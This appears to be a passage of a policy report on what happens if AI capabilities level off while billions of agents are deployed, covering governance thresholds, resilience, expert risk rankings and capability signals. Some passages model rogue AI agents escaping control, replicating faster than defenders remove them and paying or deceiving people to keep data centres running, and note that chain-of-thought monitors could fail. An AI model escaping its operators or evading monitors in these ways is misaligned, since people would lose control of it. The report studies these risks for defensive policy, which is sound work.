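### A bad month and a permanent loss

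Many agents could escape their operators' control and do enormous damage, but this would be a takeover of the world only if people could not get control back. Cappelen and colleagues use a somewhat different criterion, counting a disaster as existential if it kills everyone, drastically reduces the population over thousands of years, or leaves people unable to make meaningful choices. They do not count a world in which AI systems hold political power but people keep a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Most people would presumably still call that a takeover, and object to it, if nobody could reverse it.

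A group of escaped AI agents dies out if defenders remove instances faster than the group can replace them. Suppose each rogue instance starts a new one every ten days. If defenders find and remove an instance after five days on average, it will have started only half a new one on average, and the group shrinks. If they take 20 days, it will have started two, and the group grows until it runs short of computers or the defenders improve. During a plateau, the agents' abilities change slowly, while defenders can learn to find them faster. If models keep improving, what defenders learn may apply only to older versions.

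Even a growing group of AI agents would depend on people for a long time. Data centres need electricity, cooling, spare parts and new chips, and people would still have to provide all of these if AI plateaued while weak at physical work. Those people could cut the power or refuse to make repairs. The agents could pay or deceive some of them, but would have to keep doing so for years against opponents about as capable as themselves. A permanent takeover by moderately capable systems therefore seems unlikely unless people have also handed over control of weapons, police powers or essential supplies.

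Even a recoverable loss of control could kill thousands of people if hospitals, payments and food deliveries all ran on the agents that had to be switched off, because the old methods would take time to restore. A government could also do permanent harm without any loss of control, by using the obedient AI officials that Barak warns of to entrench itself.

### Plateaus as survival stories

The basic argument for AI risk has two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues ask for a convincing story of how humanity survives, in which one of these premises fails, rather than the usual story of how it is destroyed. They think this puts the burden of proof on people who reject the risk.

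"AI Survival Stories" describes four ways humanity could survive AI. In a "technical plateau", the science proves too difficult for anyone to build extremely powerful AI. In a "cultural plateau", humanity bans it. In the other two, people build such systems and survive, either because the systems' goals don't lead them to destroy humanity or because people can reliably detect and disable any whose goals would.

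Cappelen and colleagues raise three objections to relying on a technical plateau. First, AI that reaches human level might improve itself beyond it. Second, millions of human-level AIs could be dangerous without becoming more capable, which is the supernumerosity argument again. Third, increases in computing power have improved models so predictably that human-level AI seems likely to arrive. They acknowledge the reply that bigger language models may never learn to plan, or may run out of human text to learn from, but think this applies more to the next few decades than to the next few thousand years.

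That time span explains much of the disagreement about what a plateau would mean. Cappelen and colleagues ask what could keep humanity safe for millennia, so their technical plateau has to last, and they define it to rule out AI that could destroy humanity, whether by itself or through terrorists. That is why they can say it "requires very little of us". A plateau of five or fifteen years is temporary, and AI may not be safe at the level it reaches. Such a plateau delays more dangerous AI, and whether the delay is useful depends on what people do with it.

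### When progress starts again

Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, argues that a plateau could make the period after it more dangerous. He expects plateaus to be temporary, whether the cause is technical or economic, because cheaper computing and better algorithms would eventually make AI attractive to investors again.

He worries that the plateau itself will lead to complacency. When nothing dramatic happens, politicians lose interest in regulation, and companies press them to remove rules so that progress can restart. People who warned of fast-growing dangers seem to have raised a false alarm. Officials may then distrust the rules those people proposed and their next warning.

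Mass deployment changes this argument, which Leicht made when far fewer people and companies relied on AI. With billions of agents in use, the public would hear about frauds, outages and misbehaving agents every week, so people would keep paying attention to AI. Complacency would probably be limited to takeover risk. Regulators would become good at handling the problems of familiar models and start to treat takeover as an old fear that experience had refuted. They would be right about those models, and could easily assume, wrongly, that the same was true of their successors.

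Meanwhile, resources accumulate, which Leicht calls an overhang. The first kind he describes is a buildup of computing power, energy and skilled people. If language models had arrived when computing was 100 times cheaper, to use his example, they would have improved and perhaps spread much faster, leaving less time to study them or pass laws.

The growth rates in Genewein and colleagues' report suggest how large such an overhang could be. Computing per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, while investment in chips has grown about 2.5-fold and the computing power used in the largest training runs about fourfold. After a five-year plateau with flat investment, the same budget would buy 7.6 times as much computing, equal to about a year and a half of normal growth in training runs. If investment had kept growing at its old rate because companies needed chips to run billions of agents, the increase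 would be about 740-fold, or nearly five years' growth. A developer with a new method could then make a jump in one training run that would otherwise have taken several years and several generations of models.

Those data centres would be busy serving customers, whom a developer would have to turn away to use them for training. The developer also might not find enough data or have time for the necessary experiments. The overhang is therefore an upper limit on a jump, and the actual jump would probably be smaller. It could still be much larger than any step between two models so far.

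Leicht also describes an adoption overhang. Weaknesses in early chatbots did little harm because few people depended on them or gave them sensitive information. After a long plateau, a new kind of AI would enter a world where the software connections, habits and trust were already in place. For example, a company might let an agent manage its suppliers' accounts for ten years without trouble because the agent is not clever enough to abuse its permissions. If the provider then replaces the model overnight, the new one gets all the same permissions, and the ten safe years are very weak evidence of what it will do.

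In a mass deployment, adoption is a more worrying overhang than spare computing power. Exploiting spare computing power takes months, because somebody has to find a new method, raise money and train a model. A model that is already trained could reach millions of agents in an afternoon. Customers could insist on slower changes, but if the new model were far better, those who waited would expect to lose business to competitors who switched sooner.

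### Danger from a different kind of AI

Leicht adds that the next kind of AI may be dangerous in new ways. Deep learning, the method behind current models, made AI's decisions harder to inspect than those of simpler programs. But the resulting systems do not seem to pursue a single goal as blindly as some early writers on AI risk feared. Methods that make one kind of system safer may therefore not work on the next.

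Language models might level off for reasons that do not apply to AI in general. They could keep improving at some tasks but remain poor at others they would need to transform the world, such as learning an unfamiliar job over many months. Chess programs are an extreme example, since each generation plays better than the last but none will ever be able to run a company. Such a limit would be good evidence about language models but very weak evidence about systems that learn in other ways, and the human brain is proof that at least one other way exists.

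Such a system might rely much more heavily on reinforcement learning than language models do. A language model first learns to imitate human writing and is then adjusted through trial and error. A system that learned almost everything by trial and error might pursue its goals more single-mindedly and have no reason to think in readable sentences. Monitors that read an agent's chain of thought could then become useless when people most needed them. The system might also need far less computing power than today's largest models, in which case the chips to run millions of copies would already exist when somebody worked out how to build it.

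Nobody can say how long it would take to find a replacement for deep learning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017, and ChatGPT followed five years later, so even a convincing technical plateau would not justify assuming that advanced AI was many decades away. Billions of capable coding agents would help researchers look for an alternative, at least with the routine work. Still, deep learning advanced through a long series of modest improvements, and its successor might do the same, which would give people some warning. The new design might also be easier to control, but safety researchers can't assume it would be easier or harder.

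### Whether the extra time would help

In reply to Leicht, the years of a plateau are also useful. Software companies can repair old flaws, hospitals can practise working without AI, and governments can hire people who understand the technology. Researchers can study one model for long enough to find out why it misbehaves, instead of starting again every few months. Billions of agents could help them by running and checking a huge number of experiments, though the limits on parallel work apply here too. If many moderately capable agents can't find the idea that makes AI much more capable, they may not find the one that makes it safe either.

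Cappelen and colleagues' survival stories let us compare the two effects. Suppose the plateau has ended, nobody has banned more powerful AI, and humanity's survival depends on the last two stories, safe goals and reliable oversight. If safe goals fail half the time, and oversight fails in half of those cases, the chance of disaster is 25%. If people use the plateau well and each failure rate drops to 40%, the chance of disaster falls to 16%. If they become complacent and each rate rises to 60%, it is 36%. These numbers are invented, but they show that fairly small changes in preparation could matter as much as whether there is a plateau at all.

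The takeover risk after a plateau depends on how much of the preparation still works with the new kind of AI. Backups, secure software, trained staff and the legal authority to stop a dangerous system would be useful against almost anything, but detailed knowledge of one language model's inner workings might be worthless if its successor had a different design. The speed of the restart also matters, because even well-prepared regulators and researchers need some months to test the new systems before those systems have access to everything.

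The cause of the plateau affects both how much safety research gets done and how long the plateau lasts. A crash in AI investment could deprive safety research of funding, whereas a deliberate slowdown would probably enlarge safety teams. But developers would still know how to build stronger models, so a deliberate slowdown could end as soon as one of them decided to resume. If progress had stopped at a technical limit, nobody would know when a new method might overcome it.

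## Which governance measures keep their value

Some preparations would help with almost any kind of AI, but most AI-specific rules apply only to models or companies that meet some condition. A condition that picks out the right models while progress is fast may no longer do so if capabilities level off.

### What triggers a rule

The best-known trigger is the amount of computing used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to take on extra duties, such as testing for serious dangers and reporting incidents, if their general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

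This trigger is easy to check before a model's release, and during rapid progress it covers fairly few companies, all of them rich. That would change in a plateau if chips kept improving. Suppose a training run of that size costs $20 million. If better chips cut the cost by a factor of 1.5 a year, the same run would cost about $350,000 after ten years, which a medium-sized firm could afford. Hundreds of ordinary models might then count as systemic risks. But a model trained just below the threshold would stay there even with a billion instances running, because running a model doesn't add to its training total.

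The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the Commission can raise the threshold or add others so that the rule keeps singling out the most advanced models. If capabilities level off, raising the threshold would leave regulators with fewer companies to supervise, but it would also exempt models that still have the capabilities that made the original threshold seem necessary. A company can also contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model's capabilities do not pose one. This would spare many harmless models, but a company could make the same case for a moderately capable model that is dangerous only because so many copies are running.

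Tested capability is closer to what regulators care about. Under Article 51 of the Act, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, a model also counts as posing a systemic risk if technical evaluations show that it has "high impact capabilities". In a plateau, a test result stays informative for years, so regulators have time for slower and more thorough tests. They would still have to repeat the tests, because a model can do more when run for longer, and longer runs become affordable as costs fall. If the cost of a fixed AI task falls fourfold a year, $10,000 will buy as much in five years as $10 million buys now. A regulator who spends the same sum on each test would keep up with an attacker whose budget is fixed.

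Some American laws also consider a company's revenue. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and take in over $500 million a year. The revenue condition protects universities and start-ups, which would otherwise cross the compute threshold as chips got cheaper. But falling prices can push a company's revenue below the threshold even as people use its model more. In the earlier example of price competition, customers buy 30 times as many tasks, for a total of $33 billion a year. If 100 independent developers shared that equally, each would take in $330 million, and none would have the heaviest duties.

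A trigger based on reach or use suits mass deployment best, and the AI Act already has a partial one. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria include the number of parameters and the amount of training compute, as Prighter's *Annex XIII* shows. The text on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website also lists the model's autonomy, its access to tools and its number of registered users. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

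But reach is only one criterion and does not trigger the duties by itself. The Commission must find that the model has capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. A court could read "impact" broadly enough to cover a modest model with a billion instances. Or it could exclude such a model by relying on the Act's introductory recitals, which state that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". That assumption would be wrong if capabilities levelled off while mass deployment continued, so it would be worth amending the Act to make clear that scale can be enough.

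Counting registered users is also a crude way to measure deployment. A dentist with two agents and a bank with a million each count as one business user, and people who download an open-weight model may not register anywhere. Regulators would learn more from the number of instances, what they can access and how many of their actions are hard to reverse. Companies that host models could report much of this. For open-weight models, regulators would have to ask the organisations that run them.

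### Governing more than the model

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue in *Position* that testing and restricting models before release is becoming less effective. They use "model-level governance" to mean rules and safeguards based on a model's capabilities. They note that much regulation, including the AI Act and laws in New York and California, focuses on frontier developers' decisions about building and releasing models.

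This approach works only if a developer can find out before release what people will be able to do with its model. Goemans and colleagues think this is getting harder because of "non-model gains", which are improvements that don't come from a better base model. One source of these gains is using more computation when the model runs. A small Qwen model performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini when it used a method that combines many attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

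The software around a model can also make it more capable. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of this kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. Once a design like this is published, others can easily copy it. Users may also have restricted resources that the developer could not test with, such as a government's classified data on software vulnerabilities.

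Toby Ord made a related argument in 2025. He pointed out that if developers get better results by spending more on running models, a threshold on training compute becomes a poorer guide to what those models can do. But stolen and open-weight models also become less dangerous, because whoever obtains them must still pay to run them. In a plateau, that protection would weaken as computing got cheaper.

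In a plateau, almost all remaining gains would come from outside the model, so the argument for looking beyond the model applies particularly well. Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the base model still limits what clever software can achieve, and reply that more people will be able to achieve dangerous results even if that limit stays the same. That is a good answer, but they also suggest that complex systems benefit most from better base models. If so, gains from outside the model would also slow down some years into a plateau, and testing a model with the best available software would become fairly reliable again.

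Goemans and colleagues would keep model-level rules and add others:

- Rules for companies would cover internal reporting, safety committees and possibly registration or licensing. They apply to everything a company does with its models after release. But they work poorly for open-weight models, and licensing can protect established companies from competition.
- Rules for systems would apply to businesses that make a model much more capable, for example by building a hacking agent on top of it. Regulators would have to identify these among a very large number of harmless products.
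- Rules for agents would cover permissions, identifiers and communication, along with tests of many agents together.
- Rules for cloud providers could require them to verify customers or look for suspicious bursts of computing. Goemans and colleagues doubt that misuse would always stand out, and it would stand out less with a billion agents running.

Rules for agents seem the most valuable of these if capabilities level off, because they deal directly with how agents interact. Company rules would be the quickest to introduce while a few developers still run most instances.

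Rules can also apply to the organisations that use AI. A bank has duties to its customers whichever model it uses, so these rules cover open-weight models and do not depend on capability. However, Reed and colleagues point out that regulators usually assume a firm can foresee and control its own risks, which can be hard with AI. An agent chooses how to reach the goal the firm sets. A supplier may keep a known risk confidential or not realise it has created one, and two suppliers' products may be risky only in combination.

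Reed and colleagues would keep the firm primarily responsible but give its suppliers duties based on what they contributed, knew and could have prevented. Assigning these duties would be easier if capabilities leveled off, because suppliers would have years to document how an unchanged model fails.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Goemans and colleagues treat resilience as a complement to other rules, whereas *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, treats it as central. In the essay, which the Knight Institute published in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology. They also think people can limit how much power AI systems acquire.

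Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to be where the attack arrives, because a model often cannot detect what its output is for. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be a marketer or a fraudster. A criminal can also divide an attack into steps that each look innocent, and a model that refused every step that could be part of an attack would be useless to honest people. The defences they favour include spam filters, browser warnings and staff training against fraudulent emails, and checks on people who order dangerous materials against biological weapons.

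They oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers or bans on open-weight models. Like Toner, they argue that such policies would have to become harsher as training got cheaper. They also argue that the policies would leave more businesses dependent on the same few models, and compare this to the 2000s, when worms spread through many computers that all ran Microsoft Windows.

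Narayanan and Kapoor describe three groups of resilience measures that they think would help however AI develops. The first protects institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets. The second builds general capacity, for example by hiring technical experts into government and funding research on risks. The third prepares for particular harms through early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and incentives for software makers to use AI in defence. Narayanan and Kapoor also support competition, open-weight releases and multiple regulators, but more cautiously, because these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

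*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight Institute in May 2026, accepts that AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, putting hospitals, schools and power grids at real risk. It argues that restricting access might gain a few months, which governments should use, as Toner proposed, to prepare for wide availability.

They also explain that governments neglect resilience because it requires new laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. A plateau would give governments more time but would not make their agencies better at cooperating.

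A plateau strengthens their case, because restrictions would become less effective over time while defences stayed useful. But two parts of it look too optimistic. They wrote that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail in minor tasks and face "immediate shutdown and redesign". After June's alarm, OpenAI staff let the ExploitGym run continue without shutting down or redesigning the system.

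Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. In a donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI outperformed professional fundraisers. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because little money was at stake and many people like giving to charity, but it is enough to make the prediction a poor basis for policy.

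### Objections from people who expect rapid progress

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes that adoption will be slow. Hospitals may take years to approve a diagnostic system, but the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The AI Futures Project argues that the least cautious users determine how fast AI spreads. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion is still in charge, so the figure is weak evidence about autonomous agents. But the objection matters for a plateau with mass deployment, because in that case caution has by definition not kept the number of agents small.

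The sharper disagreement is about control. The AI Futures Project supports monitoring and limited access as early measures, but compares using them against a superintelligence to relying on ordinary web security against Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. It argues that the only good defence against an opponent that capable is to make sure the AI doesn't want to harm people. It accepts that ordinary controls might work indefinitely if AI remained "minimally-intelligent and unagentic". The two camps would therefore agree about a plateau that began with weak chatbots, but might disagree about one that began with billions of capable agents, even if none was superintelligent.

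The camps also disagree about how to treat uncertain dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe from misaligned AI speculative, because further research might show that the risk is zero. The AI Futures Project takes this to mean that governments should give the risk low priority, and compares that view to the belief some people held in early March 2020 that a COVID-19 pandemic was too speculative to worry about. It argues that not knowing whether a risk is zero is no reason to act as if it were. This is logically right, though it doesn't determine how much anyone should spend on the risk. People could easily forget this point after several quiet years, when complacency about AI takeover is most likely.

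### What both camps support

In November 2025, people from both camps published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They agree that AI will remain a fairly normal technology until it reaches "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything top human experts can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that the world would not be normal if such systems arrived within a decade. They disagree mainly about how likely that is.

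This makes their shared policies a good starting point for a plateau below strong AGI. Under these policies, developers would disclose their safety measures, independent auditors would examine models during and after training, and the law would protect whistleblowers and outside safety researchers. Governments would employ people who understand the technology, and nobody would give current AI autonomous control over critical systems, including data centres, nuclear weapons and government decisions.

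Both camps regard alignment as unsolved and would treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They want more alignment research and controls that work even if alignment fails. The *AI 2027* camp think alignment will become essential with strong AGI, because they expect other controls to stop working. They might eventually hand important decisions to AI if someone could rigorously show that it was safe.

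The statement also calls the spread of AI through the economy generally good, partly because people learn about a technology by using it. That claim needs qualifying when there are billions of agents, because a fault could affect millions of instances before people discover it through use. Agreement has also led to little action. Six months later, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the US federal government had yet to take concrete steps on transparency, auditing or protection for safety researchers.

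### How experts ranked the risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see other people's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

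For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

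| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive races | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The order matters little, because the five average severity scores all lie between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. The risks that remained high despite pragmatic efforts are more informative. Besides the three at the top of the table, environmental harm stayed at 12%, and inequality and unemployment at 11%.

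A plateau would probably do most to reduce the danger from new capabilities and competitive races, though the experts weren't asked about one. Concentrated power and unemployment depend more on deployment, as does environmental harm, since every running instance uses electricity.

The percentages deserve less trust than the broad ranking. People who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be more worried than other experts, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Their definition of catastrophe also puts a large financial loss in the same category as a million deaths, and different experts may have imagined quite different policies when they thought about pragmatic efforts.

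The experts assigned most responsibility to general-purpose AI developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and considered users and the public most vulnerable. One compared developers to social media platforms, which that expert considered the best place to tackle misinformation. This conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for defences further from the model. Developers are well placed to act while only a few companies have strong models, but less so once anyone can download an equally good one. The experts also gave fairly little responsibility to companies that supply computing and data, which would be hard to justify if a plateau moved money and power to the owners of data centres.

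Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work, so a government cannot decide how to spend its money from their ranking alone. A moderate risk that is cheap to reduce may deserve more money than a severe one that nobody knows how to reduce.

### Dividing a budget between two worlds

Suppose a government can fund only one of two programmes. One helps hospitals, councils and small firms repair their software quickly and keep working when AI fails. It is worth 6 in a plateau and 4 if progress continues. The other pays for research on controlling AI far more capable than people, which is worth 1 in a plateau and 9 if progress continues. If p is the chance of a plateau, their expected values are

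resilience: 6p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 2p

control research: 1p + 9(1 − p) = 9 − 8p.

Both programmes are worth 5 when p is 50%. When p is 30%, the research is worth more (6.6 compared with 4.6), and when p is 70%, resilience is worth more (5.4 compared with 3.4).

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this calculation because they think nobody can put meaningful probabilities on AI risks, with no similar past events to count and no precise models to calculate from. They prefer policies that stay useful even if their assumptions are wrong. By that standard, the government should choose resilience, which is never worth less than 4. The AI Futures Project would answer that governments must act on their best guess, even a rough one. A government that wrongly expects a plateau loses 5 by funding resilience instead of research, the same amount it would lose by making the opposite mistake. Choosing resilience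 without estimating p is therefore reasonable only for someone who cares more about the worst case than the average.

A government can usually fund some of both, which makes the exact probability less important. Suppose each programme has diminishing returns, so that a quarter of the budget buys half of the programme's full value. If p is 50%, an equal split is best, with a value of about 7.1 compared with 5 for funding only one programme. If p is 30%, about a third of the money should go to resilience, and even at 10% about a fifth should.

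The value of 1 for research in a plateau may also be too low, because it assumes that the plateau lasts. If half of all plateaus ended soon enough for the research to be worth its full 9, its average value in a plateau would rise to 5, and resilience would be the better single choice only if p were above 83%. For the research to keep its value, some of it would have to apply to whatever kind of AI came next, which is far from certain.

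Measures that work whether or not capabilities level off avoid much of this problem. The joint statement supports several, including audits and limits on AI control of critical systems. *Radical Optionality* similarly argues for building government capacity, on the grounds that AI might transform society within ten years and that nobody knows what it will be able to do.

| Measure | In a plateau | If progress continues |
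|---|---|---|
| Audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection | Reveal faults that many instances share | Reveal dangerous new capabilities |
| Technical experts in government | Can supervise widespread use | Can assess new models quickly |
| No autonomous AI control of critical systems | Limits damage from common faults | Limits what a more capable AI could seize |
| Faster software repairs, screening of DNA orders and tested fallbacks | Work against familiar threats for years | Still reduce harm from many new ones |
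| Multi-year safety studies of one model | Stay relevant while people use it | Soon out of date |
| Payments to firms that train junior staff | Prevent a shortage of experts | Partly wasted if AI replaces the experts too |
| Delaying the release of frontier models | Gains little once rivals catch up | Gives defenders a few months |
| Training-compute thresholds | Increasingly catch ordinary models | Single out leading developers if regulators update them |
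| Speed limits on AI that builds its successors | Little to slow down | Give people time to test each generation |

Open-weight releases are harder to classify because their value depends on whether capabilities level off. In a plateau, they help customers leave a provider that treats them badly and let defenders study the same models that criminals use. If progress continues, each release could put a more dangerous capability beyond anyone's control. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously encourage open releases while staying ready to change course, but a government that changes its mind cannot withdraw models that people have already downloaded. The government could reduce this risk by encouraging the release of only those models that defenders have had a year or two to study. The leading companies would then face weaker competition from open models, at least until capabilities leveled off.

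## How to tell which world is arriving

The choice between resilience and research on controlling stronger AI depends on how likely a plateau is, and that estimate should change as evidence comes in. In this scenario, capability levels off while deployment keeps growing, but many common measures mix the two. A developer's revenue, for example, grows both when its models improve and when customers find more uses for old ones, so sales can reach a record with or without a plateau. In late 2026, capability was rising quickly, and most available signs of deployment were rising too.

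### Capability signals

The broadest measure of what models can do is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI built by combining results from nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. The index can track models over a longer period than any single test. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The first reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that scores had risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for models without this feature.

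Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the record rose by 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 a year. Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable's score is only one data point.

In a plateau, developers would keep releasing models, but each would barely beat the record. A plateau would take a long time to recognise, because every score is uncertain. The 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro ran from 159 to 165, a range equal to about five months of growth at the recent pace. Releases also come in bursts. Between late April and the start of August 2026, the record rose only from 161.7 to 162.5, an annual rate of less than three points. Anyone who declared a plateau that summer would have had to retract the claim in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra,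 which now scores 169.

METR's time horizons are easier to picture but cover a narrower range of work. They also depend on the success rate chosen. In the METR data that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduced in October, the 50% horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, released about two months later. The 80% horizon rose by only about 40%, from 49 to 70 minutes. The 80% horizon is a better guide to whether an operator can leave an agent unattended. By early 2026 it had reached about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

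Human working time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily with length. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If models improved at a constant rate, their horizons would grow quickly between 2 and 30 minutes and then appear to slow down.

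Progress can slow without levelling off. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that the slower pace would return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on computing. Even at that pace, a 12-hour horizon would reach 108 hours in two years. The OECD's stalled scenario allowed only one more doubling before 2030.

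New benchmarks can detect abilities that older ones miss. In November, METR published results from a larger set of tasks, some much longer and more open-ended than before. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The models did much worse when success was a matter of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked the models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

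Results on other new tests are similarly uneven. Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, which tests computer operation, but 51.4% on AutomationBench, according to Anthropic's own results as listed in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether AI can automate AI research, and Stewart (2026) summed up the result in *The Epoch Brief* as "not yet".

A plateau could therefore begin in one kind of work while another keeps advancing. The newsletter *AI #196* by thezvi reported in late November that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers. If that account is right, AI helped solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics in the same month that METR found it could not write a useful test. The judgment tasks matter more for mass deployment because they affect how closely people have to supervise an agent.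 If only those tasks plateaued, agents would still have plenty of coding to do, and people would remain in charge of deciding what to code.

AI's contribution to AI research could give an earlier warning, since it affects models that nobody outside the developer has seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed outside attempt to measure this contribution, found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that on Anthropic's internal index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

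METR considers these estimates very uncertain. The index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that much of the acceleration visible in Anthropic's public models came from catching up with competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it.

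By itself, the share of research tasks that AI performs is a poor signal of whether capabilities are leveling off, because in a plateau the pace of improvement would fall even if AI did more of the work. For example, AI could write all the code at a laboratory whose models had stopped improving.

### Deployment signals

Nobody publishes a reliable count of the agents running worldwide, so researchers estimate how many the available chips could run. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) count each continuously running model session as one agent. Such an agent works 168 hours a week, about as many as four full-time employees. Stewart estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once using frontier models, or almost 2 billion using a much cheaper model.

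These figures show that the scenario's billions of instances are physically possible within a few years, but not that there will be demand for them. Li and Bye think the main uncertainty is whether demand will grow fast enough to avoid a glut of the new chips.

The capacity to run AI agents is growing quickly. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the chips sold so far could run 4.6 times as many agents as a year earlier, although their raw computing power had grown only 2.6-fold. Running agents also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. The Russian technology site iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives the period as mid-2025 to mid-2026 and the 90% range as 4.2 to 5.1. iXBT also reports that when Epoch AI checked its estimate with a real model, one of the newest Nvidia chips achieved about half of the predicted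 throughput. Epoch AI expects growth to slow because the next generation of chips brings a smaller improvement than the last.

Hours of agent work would be a better measure of the risks in this scenario than computing capacity, which includes idle chips that harm nobody. The measure would be more useful if operators separately reported the hours worked by agents that could spend money or change records, since an agent that only summarises documents for someone who reads them does no harm either.

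Official surveys of businesses have the opposite weakness: they record real use but very little about its scale. The British survey mentioned earlier found that about three quarters of financial firms used AI by late 2024. If the rest began using it, the number of firms using AI would rise by a third, while the number of agents could rise a thousandfold. Asking firms how often they let AI act without approval would make surveys more informative. Measuring frequency of use is a step in that direction. Stewart reports that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled, but that includes people typing questions into a chat window.

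The price per completed task connects the cost of AI with its reliability. Suppose an attempt costs a, a person spends h on checking it, and the attempt succeeds with probability s. If the checker recognises every failure and the agent tries again, the average cost of a completed task is

(a + h)/s.

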